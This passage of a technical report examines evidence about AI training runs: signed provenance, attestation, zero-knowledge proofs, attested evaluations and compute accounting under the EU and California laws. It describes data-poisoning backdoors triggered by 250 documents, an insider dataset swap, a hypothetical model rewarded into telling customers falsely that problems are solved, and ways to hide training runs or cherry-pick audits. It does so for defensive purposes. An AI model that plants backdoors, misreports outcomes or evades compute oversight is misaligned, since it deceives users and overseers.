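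The 2–10% figure also depends on some favourable assumptions. It includes 0.5–1.5% for hashing with an optimised program, but the program tested added 1.6–3.3%. It excludes the extra overhead of determinism when developers split each layer's matrices among several GPUs. Generating the proofs is a separate expense, estimated at a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

They expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months, or around the middle of 2029, if work on 13 open problems goes well, compared with six to ten years for custom verification chips. The riskiest problem is proving the backward pass. They write that nobody has demonstrated this for a model with a million parameters or more, although they also credit VeriLoRA with proving backward passes at 13 billion. Presumably the first claim refers to proving the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, which VeriLoRA doesn't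 attempt. Another unsolved problem is matching the messages on the network to the arrays in the training code.

The first version would cover only dense models (those that use all their parameters for every token) trained in one data centre. Support for mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, both increasingly important to the strongest models, would have to come later. The design could also keep a running total of the computation used in training, to support claims about compute thresholds.

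### FlashProve and proofs of individual answers

Proofs of inference are much closer to practical use than proofs of training. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers from EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. A provider commits to a model once and then proves that each answer came from it.

FlashProve was tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 GPU can prove about 110 tokens per second. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes 17 to 21 seconds to check.

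Xia and colleagues report that an earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove inference on 2,048 tokens for a 13-billion-parameter model. FlashProve is about 40 times as fast, though on a newer GPU. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes real-time proofs of inference for frontier models as increasingly plausible in the coming years.

FlashProve could connect an answer to a training record through its commitment to the weights. Suppose Alder's build platform computed that commitment from the finished model and listed it in the provenance statement next to the SHA-256 digest 7c4e…. A customer could then check that the answer came from the committed weights and that the platform had tied those weights to run-0417. The platform has to compute the commitment itself, because otherwise Alder could pair a genuine digest with a commitment to a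 different model. If FlashProve needs the weights in a different number format, Alder also has to record the conversion.

Such proofs could also show which model generated each piece of synthetic training data, so a developer wouldn't have to trust the provider's claim. At 110 tokens per second, a million outputs of 1,024 tokens would take one GPU about 108 days, and the proofs would take up nearly 19 terabytes.

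FlashProve's speed on inference doesn't carry over to training, which also has a backward pass. In inference, the weights stay the same between requests, so the provider can use one commitment, which takes about 39 minutes to compute, for roughly 16 million requests. Full training changes the weights at every step, and recomputing a commitment like this for 100,000 steps would take more than seven years on the same machine.

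The proof software also has to be correct. FlashProve's developers used the proof assistant Lean to verify the protocol's main security properties and to build a slow reference verifier. According to Pogorelec, the developers don't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so people have to compare them by hand.

### How the four kinds of evidence compare

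A producer can combine these methods, for example by signing a record of the whole run, training on attested hardware, and letting an auditor replay a sample of the steps. Zero-knowledge proofs make the most sense when the producer can't show its data or weights to any auditor and the verifier won't rely on a chip maker. They are currently practical only for small fine-tuning jobs. The overhead figures below come from different models and hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

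| Evidence | Whom the verifier has to trust | Added cost | Scale reached | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed provenance | The build platform and its administrators | Low, mostly hashing and record-keeping | A small image model in Google's public test | The platform reported these inputs and this output |
| Hardware attestation | The chip makers, and anyone with physical access to the machines | 11–24% on one server with eight GPUs | About 43 billion parameters | Genuine hardware loaded approved software, whose key signed the checkpoint |
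| Replay audit after training | The auditor, who sees the data and weights | Repeating the sampled steps, plus storage and deterministic training | Sampled steps on models of up to 14 billion parameters | The sampled steps match the record |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each step | The cryptography, the equations and the proof software | About 1,000 times the cost of the step | One adapter step at 13 billion parameters | The step followed the declared rule on committed data, usually in fixed point |
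| Zero-knowledge proof of sampled steps | The same, plus whoever controls the network device | 2–10% (estimate) | Not yet built | The sampled steps match the committed procedure and the recorded traffic |

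## Checking an attestation and judging what it says about behaviour

Evidence about a training run protects people only if a recipient checks it and rejects models that fail. Software can do most of the checking in minutes. Deciding how far to trust a model that passes is much harder, because the evidence covers how the model was made, while its users care about how it behaves.

### The verifier's procedure

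The verifier needs two documents before it starts. One lists the builders it trusts. SLSA's *Build*, a guide to verifying artifacts, suggests mapping each pair of signing key and builder identity to the highest level the verifier will credit, so a platform that claims Level 3 may count only as Level 2. The other document sets out what this model's record ought to contain. The verifier then takes these steps:

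1. Match the digest. It hashes the downloaded file and finds a statement with that digest as its subject.
2. Check the signature on the envelope, and the proof that the transparency log contains the entry.
3. Check that this builder may sign for this model, by looking up the key and `builder.id` together.
4. Compare the build type and every external parameter with the written expectations. SLSA advises rejecting any parameter the verifier doesn't recognise, but a verifier can accept all values of a harmless one, such as the number of GPUs.
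5. Follow the inputs back. It compares each dependency's digest with the expected one, then repeats the procedure on that dependency's own record. *Atlas* traces the chain as far as the verifier's policy requires and caches the results, which cut checking time by up to half in preliminary tests.
6. Check any hardware quote, including whether it is fresh.
7. Record the verdict.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking a model's attestation as close as possible to when the model is used, ideally just before a program loads it into memory. The same check can also enforce rules that signatures don't cover, such as a ban on pickle files, which can run code when a program opens them.

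Freshness is hard to verify after a training run ends, because a verifier can no longer send the machine a new random number to include in that run's quote. A later verifier can instead check that the quote contains the random number logged for the run at the time.

The verifier also has to check whether the chip maker has since withdrawn trust in the machine's firmware. Imamura (2026) explains in *Attestable Audit* that a certificate issued under revoked firmware fails verification, and that the remedy is to repeat the computation on an updated machine. That is practical for a code scan, but a large model would have to be trained again. A verifier will probably want a rule for this case, perhaps accepting the old quote if the run ended well before anyone found the firmware flaw.

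### A run with one planted fault

Suppose a retailer wants to use Alder's support model, `helpdesk-8b`. Alder logged the data root 9e02… on November 2. That night an insider points the name `support-chats` to a copy of the dataset with 250 substituted conversations. The next morning's job trains on the copy, inside a protected virtual machine, and produces weights with the digest 3e88…. The platform correctly computes the root of the data it loaded, 5be1….

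| Check | Result | How a failure usually shows itself |
|---|---|---|
| Digest | Match | No statement has this file as its subject, because someone edited or converted it without a record |
| Signature and log | Valid | The signature does not verify, or the log has no such entry |
| Builder | On the list | The signature is genuine but comes from a stranger, or from the platform's notebook mode |
| Parameters | Match | An unfamiliar repository, branch or parameter |
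| Inputs | Mismatch: 5be1… instead of 9e02… | A digest differs, or a dependency has no record |
| Hardware quote | Valid | An old random number, unexpected measurements, revoked firmware or a debugging mode |

Only the input check reveals the fault, and SLSA makes that check optional. The parameters match because the external parameter is the name `support-chats`, which hasn't changed. Even the input check could have passed if the platform had copied the root from a script that the insider controlled.

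Checking provenance would have exposed two attacks on ordinary software. SLSA cites the browser extension The Great Suspender, where an attacker published a version that did not come from its stated source. Provenance would have shown the real source. In the Codecov attack, someone used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file, and provenance would have shown that the file didn't come from the expected build.

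The retailer can store its verdict in SLSA's *verification summary* format:

```
"subject": [
  {"name": "helpdesk-8b.safetensors", "digest": {"sha256": "3e88…"}}
],
"predicateType": "SLSA verification summary v1",
"predicate": {
  "verifier": {"id": "retailer model gate"},
  "timeVerified": "2026-11-20T14:05:00Z",
  "resourceUri": "helpdesk-8b",
  "policy": {"uri": "support-model policy", "digest": {"sha256": "e5a0…"}},
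  "inputAttestations": [{"digest": {"sha256": "77f2…"}}],
  "verificationResult": "FAILED",
  "verifiedLevels": ["FAILED"]
}
```

The format has no standard field for the reason, so the retailer would have to add an extension or a note about the mismatched root.

Summaries are more useful when a model passes. The retailer's branches can rely on one verdict instead of repeating every check. Alder could also show its private records to an auditor and give customers only the summary. Customers then have to decide which signers to accept for each verifier, since otherwise Alder could sign a summary in the auditor's name.

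A summary can also include the number of dependencies at each level. For Alder's model, it might list two at Level 3 and one at Level 0, but it would not show that the Level 0 dependency is the base model.

### A signature without an expectation

If the retailer had only checked the signature, it would have had a valid and accurate record of training on 5be1… and no reason to object. A root is useful only to someone who knows which root to expect. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026), a paper on engineering by AI agents, describes other ways genuine evidence can mislead. A test result may be out of date, irrelevant, or from a different commit.

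SLSA describes three ways to form expectations, and they suit models to different degrees:

- The verifier accepts the first version it receives and flags later changes. A poisoned first version then becomes the standard, and retraining on new data will set off alerts even when nothing is wrong.
- The producer publishes the expectations. This is practical, but a dishonest producer can publish ones that fit whatever it did.
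- The source repository contains them. If `helpdesk.yaml` had listed the root 9e02… and not just a name, the platform could have refused to start the insider's job.

Whoever writes the expectations should log them before the run. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes this for a funding agency that uses a model to assess applications. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs and logs the digests of the approved model, scoring rubric, prompt template and software, so that it can't later redefine the correct configuration to match the one it used.

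### Six claims about a model

Suppose the insider never acted, and the retailer receives the original model, 7c4e…, which passes every check. The retailer can make some claims about the model with confidence, but not others. The table lists these claims from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that can support it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| This is the same file | A digest from a trusted source | Who made it |
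| A known party made it | A signature from an expected signer | How they made it |
| They made it by the declared process | Provenance from an isolated platform, attested hardware, or a replay of sampled steps | Inputs that nobody recorded |
| Nothing undeclared went in | Hermetic training with reviewed code on attested hardware, an exact replay of the whole run, or a proof of every step | Whether the declared inputs were any good, and what went into the base model |
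| It behaved well in certain tests | Evaluation results tied to the file's digest | Everything outside the tests |
| It behaves safely in use | No single kind of evidence; broad testing and monitoring make it more likely | Rare situations and hidden triggers |

Establishing one of these claims doesn't always require establishing the one before it. For example, anyone can test a file of unknown origin, and a buyer may learn more about its behaviour from good test results than from a perfect training record.

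People are most likely to be misled when they infer good behaviour from a declared process. Koch proposes fixing in advance which properties each source of evidence may establish. Under that rule, a build platform's signature can establish how a model was built, but such signatures, however many there are, are not evidence that the model is safe. The Coalition for Secure AI also cautions that signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training and the data.

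### An accurate manifest that contains an attack

Now suppose that a contractor wrote the 250 bad conversations, so they were in Alder's dataset before November 2. Alder hashes them with the rest, logs the root and trains as declared. Every check passes, and even a zero-knowledge proof of every training step would be valid.

Such a small number can matter even in very large datasets. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. They aimed to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

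The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens. The researchers counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, and the rises exceeded 200.

Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference. Alder's job, with an 8-billion-parameter model and 120,000 conversations, is only slightly outside that range.

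Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to reveal the poisoning. If a dataset of a billion documents contains 250 poisoned ones, an auditor who reads 10,000 at random has about a 0.25% chance of finding any. Ordinary tests can also miss the backdoor because they don't include the trigger. The fine-tuned models kept their general abilities and behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase similar, but not identical, to the trigger.

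The study doesn't show that 250 documents are enough to make a finished commercial model dangerous. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training after pre-training. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

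They also found that attacks needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch, possibly because the model has to learn the behaviour over several successive updates. This is slightly encouraging for replay audits, because an attacker who puts all the poisoned examples into one or two steps to avoid a spot check may end up with a weaker backdoor.

### Bad behaviour from clean data

A model can develop unwanted behaviour without an attacker. Souly and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Qi and others whose title states that fine-tuning can compromise a model's safety "even when users do not intend to". For example, if Alder's conversations all show helpful staff doing what customers ask, a model tuned on them could become less willing to refuse a dangerous request.

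The objective can also be at fault. Suppose Alder's reinforcement learning rewards the model whenever a customer closes a ticket. The model may learn to tell people that their problem is solved when it isn't. The grader's code would be free of bugs, its digest would be in the record, and a replay would reproduce the dishonest model exactly.

These cases make provenance weak evidence of safety, but it can still help people respond when a model turns out to be unsafe.

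### Finding every affected model

Suppose Alder learns in June that the contractor planted the 250 conversations. It searches its records for runs that list the root 9e02… and finds run-0417, which produced 7c4e…. It then follows the links forward to the reinforcement-learned model 83be…, the merged model 2fd7…, the converted file 6ac9… and the 4-bit file f054…. Alder can publish the five digests so that any customer can check in seconds whether they have one of these files.

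The sampler's seed shows when training used each bad conversation. With 250 bad conversations shuffled among 120,000, the first would appear around step 8 on average, so there is no useful clean checkpoint to resume from, and Alder has to repeat the fine-tune from `base-8b`.

A framework bug can be easier to contain. Suppose the engineers also installed a new container image when they restarted Alder's own base-model run with half the learning rate, and the image later proves faulty. The segment records show that the checkpoint at step 58,000 came before the change, so Alder can resume from there and repeat 42,000 steps instead of 100,000.

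Records also shorten the search for an unknown cause. If last month's model behaved well and this month's doesn't, comparing their statements might show that only the data root and one library changed, while the code and base model stayed the same, so investigators would start with the data and the library. The Coalition for Secure AI describes a similar use, in which auditors trace a biased model back to a compromised data source or pipeline step.

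The search finds only models whose makers recorded their inputs by digest. Hashing would identify an unlabelled copy of f054…, but not a new fine-tune of it. The search also does little good unless someone acts on the result. SLSA makes the same point about monitoring services, which check many packages and publish the failures.

### Attested evaluations

A training record is more informative when test results refer to the same digest. Evaluators often know a model only by its provider's name for it, which can be ambiguous. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) reports that models with different names sometimes had the same "system fingerprint", a value meant to identify a service's configuration. It proposes that providers run models in TEEs and sign each answer with a key tied to the exact weights and settings.

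Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *Laminator*, apply this approach to the documentation that accompanies models. They use "property cards" to cover datasheets about training data, model cards about training and test results, and inference cards about individual answers. A small program inside a TEE measures the property. For accuracy, it hashes the model and the test set, runs the test, and obtains a quote over

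(H(M), H(D), a)

where M is the model, D the test set and a the accuracy. The verifier keeps a list of which programs may attest to which properties, much like SLSA's list of builders. A program approved to measure the gender balance of a dataset can't vouch for a model's accuracy.

Hashing and signing added at most 0.35% to the time of an accuracy test and 0.32% to training. These figures are relative to the same job running in a TEE without hashing and signing, so they exclude the time the TEE itself adds. The models were tiny, with at most 15 million parameters, and ran on a CPU. One text classifier with 2 million parameters took about two and a half days to train.

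Attesting single answers took much longer, adding 40% to nearly 4,000% to the time. Signing them with a key that the hardware had attested only once cut the added time to between 17% and 117%, going by the paper's timings. Duddu and colleagues note that attestation guarantees which computation took place, not that it was correct, so a flawed fairness test would still produce a valid card.

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to language models and to parties who distrust each other. The developer sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The TEE runs the test and publishes a signed result, with digests of the weights, test code and questions, in a transparency log. A user can later receive an answer with evidence that it came from the audited model.

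Their prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's CPU-based enclaves, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

| | Enclave, 4-bit model | Ordinary GPU, 16-bit model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 51.4% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $0.12 |

The enclave roughly doubled the cost of CPU inference, which was already about 22 times that of GPU inference, so running the model in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as running it on a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect confidential GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

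They used the 4-bit model because of the enclave's limits, and suggest that a developer could deploy the full model and treat the audit of the smaller one as a valid approximation. The 7.5-point gap on MMLU is a reason for caution. An attested score applies to one digest, so a retailer running Alder's f054… should want results for f054….

In a 2026 pilot described in *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unused prompts from AILuminate, a private safety benchmark, inside an H100 GPU on Google Cloud. The evaluator, a non-profit called AVERI, did not receive the weights, and the design was meant to keep Google from seeing the prompts. A developer that has seen the prompts can train on them, which makes the score less meaningful.

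Trask and colleagues report no scores. Their figure of less than 5% computing overhead comes from NVIDIA, not the pilot. They acknowledge that AVERI could not inspect all of the code that ran the model, that outsiders cannot rebuild the base system image, and that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google on several points. Trask and colleagues found legal agreements and code review to be a bigger obstacle than computing overhead.

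Even if each attested test is flawless, a developer can run many audits and publish only the favourable ones, as Imamura points out. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing any one test, and the results are independent, a developer who runs 20 tests has an 88% chance of obtaining at least one genuine certificate. Buyers and regulators should therefore name the required tests and settings in advance. Imamura also recommends that a neutral party host the machines, to guard against physical attacks.

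## Training records as evidence for legal and compute-threshold claims

Some laws apply to a developer because of how it trained a model, regardless of how the model performs in tests. Whether they apply usually depends on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. A good training record contains most of the figures needed to support a claim about that number, although the laws require much less.

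### What the rules ask developers to state

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The Act also requires technical documentation that covers the number of parameters, the origin of the data, the training time and the computation used. The Commission's AI Office can request this documentation. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless their models pose a systemic risk.

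Every developer of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of its training content. In the Commission's July 2025 template, developers report the main public datasets, the rough size of each type of data, and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. They can complete it without computing any digests. If a developer logged a data manifest before training, an auditor could recompute the summary from the committed snapshot.

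A company that modifies someone else's model takes on these duties only if the change is large. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. If `base-8b` trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the threshold is 2.4 × 10²³. Alder's fine-tune used eight H100s for 99 minutes. Even at the chip's top 16-bit speed of about 989 trillion operations per second, that comes to 4.7 × 10¹⁹ operations, about one five-thousandth of the threshold.

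California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The California Department of Technology reproduces the law's definition of a frontier developer, which covers anyone who has used or intends to use that much computing power on a model. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model therefore seems to fall outside the definition. Because the definition includes intent, a training plan logged before training starts could also be relevant evidence.

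Frontier developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A California Assembly analysis notes that the bill sets no particular standard for these disclosures. A separate state law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training datasets.

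Neither the EU AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to sign their training records or make them independently checkable. The Commission can fine a developer, and California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty under SB 53, so lying is risky. But a figure in an unsigned document is no easier to check than Upstage's training logs were.

New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) describes them as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, says California's SB 53 inspired both laws. It describes California's approach as letting companies design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims.

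California may soon ask for more. The state must review its definitions every year, with the first review due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The reviewers must aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer", according to the statute text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Compute currently suits that aim poorly because outsiders rarely have the figures.

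In November 2026 California also published recommendations, not yet law, for independent safety testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says two recently signed bills will supply some of the inspectors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

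### Working out a compute claim

For an ordinary dense language model, a common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from counting operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. For Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, this gives:

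6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the EU threshold and a bit over a third of California's.

A verifier can check each factor against the training record:

| Factor | Where the record supports it | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 6 operations | The code commit, which defines the model and the update rule | The code may repeat the forward pass to save memory, which raises the figure to about 8 |
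| 405 billion parameters | The weights file behind the subject's digest, where anyone with the file can count them | In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count |
| 15.6 trillion tokens | The steps in each segment, multiplied by the batch size and text length in the configuration | The job may have run steps that no segment lists |
| Number of chips | The accelerator entries, supported by hardware quotes | Machines outside the platform may have helped |
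| Hours | The start and finish times of every segment | The platform's clock may be wrong |
| Utilization | The training log, listed as a byproduct | The job reports its own speed |

Counting all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only the active ones can greatly overstate the computation. For Llama 4 Maverick, the result would be about 24 times too high. The formula also leaves out the computation that attention uses to compare tokens with one another. This adds only about 4% for Llama 3 at its usual length of 8,192 tokens, but it would add much more for very long texts.

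The last three rows of the table give a second estimate:

C = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilization

Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta also reported that its GPUs ran at 38–43% of their peak speed and that the job spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. With useful training time set at 90%, these figures give 3.8 to 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which agrees well with the first estimate.

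The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because engineers usually calculate utilization from tokens processed per second and the same 6N operations per token. A producer that invents a token count can easily invent a matching utilization.

Chip-hours give an independent ceiling on training compute if the verifier can trust the count. At full speed, 30.84 million H100-hours would allow 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so the hours alone would not quite prove that Meta stayed under California's threshold. Using 8-bit arithmetic would double the ceiling. The same calculation can expose a wrong count. A round figure of 10 million H100-hours for this run can't be right, because even at full 16-bit speed the chips would have fallen short of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

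Precision matters less for compute-threshold claims than for disputes about data. Under the Commission's guidelines, an estimate within 30% is acceptable, and a replay audit that only needs to confirm the amount of compute can use a wide tolerance. A developer at 9 × 10²⁵ operations would need to be more careful than one at 10²⁴.

### Deciding which computation counts

Developers can honestly report different compute totals from the same logs, depending on which activities they count. The AI Act's recitals include in the total activities meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. SB 53's list does not mention synthetic data. A record that lists each activity's compute separately lets a regulator apply either rule.

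Crashes usually add little to a training run's compute. In Alder's base-model run, two faults wasted 1,070 of 101,070 steps, or about 1%. Abandoned experiments can add much more. Suppose a developer trains three versions of a model with different settings, using 4 × 10²⁵ operations each, and releases the best. Training the released version took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, but all three runs together took 1.2 × 10²⁶. Counting only the released version seems closer to the wording of SB 53, which refers to training the model, but the other two runs also helped to produce it. This is another reason to keep abandoned segments in the index.

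Generating synthetic data can take more compute than training on it. Generating a token takes only a forward pass, or about 2 operations per parameter, so generating 1 trillion tokens with a 405-billion-parameter model takes about 8.1 × 10²³ operations. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on those tokens takes 4.8 × 10²² operations, about a seventeenth as much. A developer that bought the text from another company may not know how much compute was used to generate it.

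Reinforcement learning mixes generation with training. Generation takes about a quarter of the operations if a job generates each attempt once and then trains on it, and more than half if the job discards three of every four attempts. A count based only on updates to the weights would miss generation. Chip-hours would include it but could overstate the number of operations, since GPUs often run well below peak speed when they generate text.

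It is harder to decide whether a distilled model's total should include the compute used to train its teacher. The student in the example above used less than 10²⁴ operations, even including the synthetic text, but its teacher might have used 3.8 × 10²⁵. Counting the teacher's training would put many small models over the EU threshold, but leaving it out would let a developer train one huge model in private and release only its students. The sensible compromise may be to list the teacher's training total on its own line in the record, so that the law can treat it separately.

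### The missing run

Even with agreed counting rules, a record covers only the computation that somebody recorded, so it can't show that no other run contributed to the model.

A complete chain of segments rules out a large amount of hidden earlier training on the same weights if Alder demonstrably drew the starting weights at random and an auditor has replayed enough of the chain. But even if the recorded run is genuine, a hidden run can contribute to it without training those weights. It could produce synthetic text, train a teacher or a reward model, or find the settings that the recorded run then used.

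A developer could also train a second model and keep no record of it. If that model never leaves the company, outsiders have no file to hash. Numbered log entries can reveal a deleted run on the platform, but not a run on machines the platform doesn't manage.

A regulator who could account for 99.8% of the world's AI computing power might still miss a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the global total is equivalent to around 20 million H100s. At 400 trillion operations per second each, about 32,000 H100s, or 0.16% of that total, could perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days.

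### Accounting for chips instead of models

Most proposals for closing this gap start with the chips. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* set out an early detailed design. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in its memory. Developers would keep transcripts of their training runs, and inspectors would check that the snapshots from a sample of chips matched a declared transcript. Governments would also track the chip supply so nobody could gather a large stock in secret.

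Sampling works well within one data centre. If a hidden run uses 1,000 of the centre's 16,000 chips, inspecting 50 chips at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one of them. For a run on 32,000 chips out of 20 million, inspectors would need to check about 1,900 chips for a 95% chance. That is still manageable, but only if the inspectors' list includes all 20 million chips and an inspection reveals what a chip was used for.

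Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a related approach called compute accounting. They wrote mainly about treaties between countries, and assumed that a government might be trying to cheat, although many of the methods would also suit domestic law. The steps are roughly:

1. Locate the chips, through physical inspections or through chips that report their own location.
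2. Keep a registry of what each chip does and for how long.
3. Verify the entries, for example by repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust.
4. Show that the remaining unverified chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run.

The fourth step is to look for the missing run by calculating chip-hours. For example, a data centre that operates 16,000 H100s for 90 days provides 34.6 million chip-hours.

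| Size of the hidden run | Chip-hours needed at 40% of peak speed | Chip-hours needed at full 16-bit speed |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | 7.0 million (20% of the total) | 2.8 million (8%) |
| 10²⁶ operations | 70 million (more than the centre has) | 28 million (81%) |

To rule out a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations, the operator has to account for at least 80% of its chip-hours, or 92% if the verifier makes no assumption about efficiency. For 10²⁶, accounting for 20% would be enough. These shares apply to one centre over one period. A developer could run a quarter of the hidden training in each of four centres, so the verifier has to add up the unverified chip-hours across all centres.

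Provenance records suit the second and third steps because each segment already lists its machines and times. But they leave out most other work on the chips, such as serving customers, so a signed registry would need an entry for every job, including jobs that produce no model.

#### Limiting the connections between chips

In another of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, inspectors would physically restrict the data flowing in and out of small groups of chips, for example 128 at a time, instead of inspecting the work itself. The chips in a group could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside it. This would leave enough capacity for sending text to users but too little for the gradients that a large training run has to exchange.

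Suppose each group is limited to sending 1 megabyte per second. A group producing 100,000 tokens per second, at 4 bytes each, would use less than half of that limit. Sending a full set of 16-bit gradients for a 405-billion-parameter model would take more than nine days. Newer training methods can compress these messages and send them less often, so the limit would need a wide margin. Scher and Thiergart list progress in distributed training among the main difficulties.

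The limit would also do little to stop a group from helping with reinforcement learning or synthetic data, because the group's output for that work is text. A million training examples could be hard to distinguish from a million answers to customers using a device on the network cable. The limit is therefore better suited to preventing a hidden pre-training run than to measuring everything that contributed to a model.

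#### Redundant checks

Scher and Thiergart also discussed secure processors that sit next to an AI chip, save snapshots of its memory and destroy themselves if someone tampers with the enclosure. They thought one version could take less than two years to design and test, and could then fit onto existing chips. They judged that most approaches they covered still needed years of research, but that inspectors with physical access could often make up for missing technology.

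A 2025 report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combined six largely independent approaches to verification. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A hidden run would have to escape all six, and verification would not depend on any single manufacturer's key. As with Shavit's design, much of the technology did not exist yet.

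*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) applies compute accounting to individual companies. To show how it divides its computing, each company would log all its workloads in a database that auditors would check. Each entry would record the GPU-hours, type of work, user, model and data. In the paper's example, a slowdown would cut the share of computing used to improve capabilities from 66% to 20%.

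They argue that the basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, but that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure to cheat. That would be enough to distinguish 66% from 20%, but not to settle a threshold claim. Assuming the same speed as before, 6% of a year's computing for a company with the equivalent of a million H100s is about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for seven hidden runs above California's threshold.

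### Who might inspect the records

Chip-hour logs and segment records are useful only to someone who can access them and compare them with what goes on inside the company. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed legislation that would give outsiders this access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles: testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, risk assessments, limits on self-improving AI, and a slower pace at the frontier. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some embedded evaluators.

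The proposal does not depend on signed training records, but the two would complement each other. A remote auditor can verify that a chain of segments is intact. An evaluator inside the company can do the checks most likely to reveal a missing run, such as looking at the job scheduler, comparing the electricity bill with the declared workloads, and asking an engineer what the other cluster is being used for. Signed records would also make it harder for the company to prepare a special set of logs for the evaluator.

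Anthropic says its evaluators will also monitor how it allocates its computing power, one of the figures it published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Anthropic's earlier proposal, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would require every frontier developer to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator.

Industry proposals tend to be vague about how measurement would work. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) criticises an OpenAI framework for specifying federal preemption of state law far more fully than the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that the rest of the framework depends on. A standard list of fields for compute claims, like the table above, would be a modest start on the methods and definitions.

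### Objections and replies

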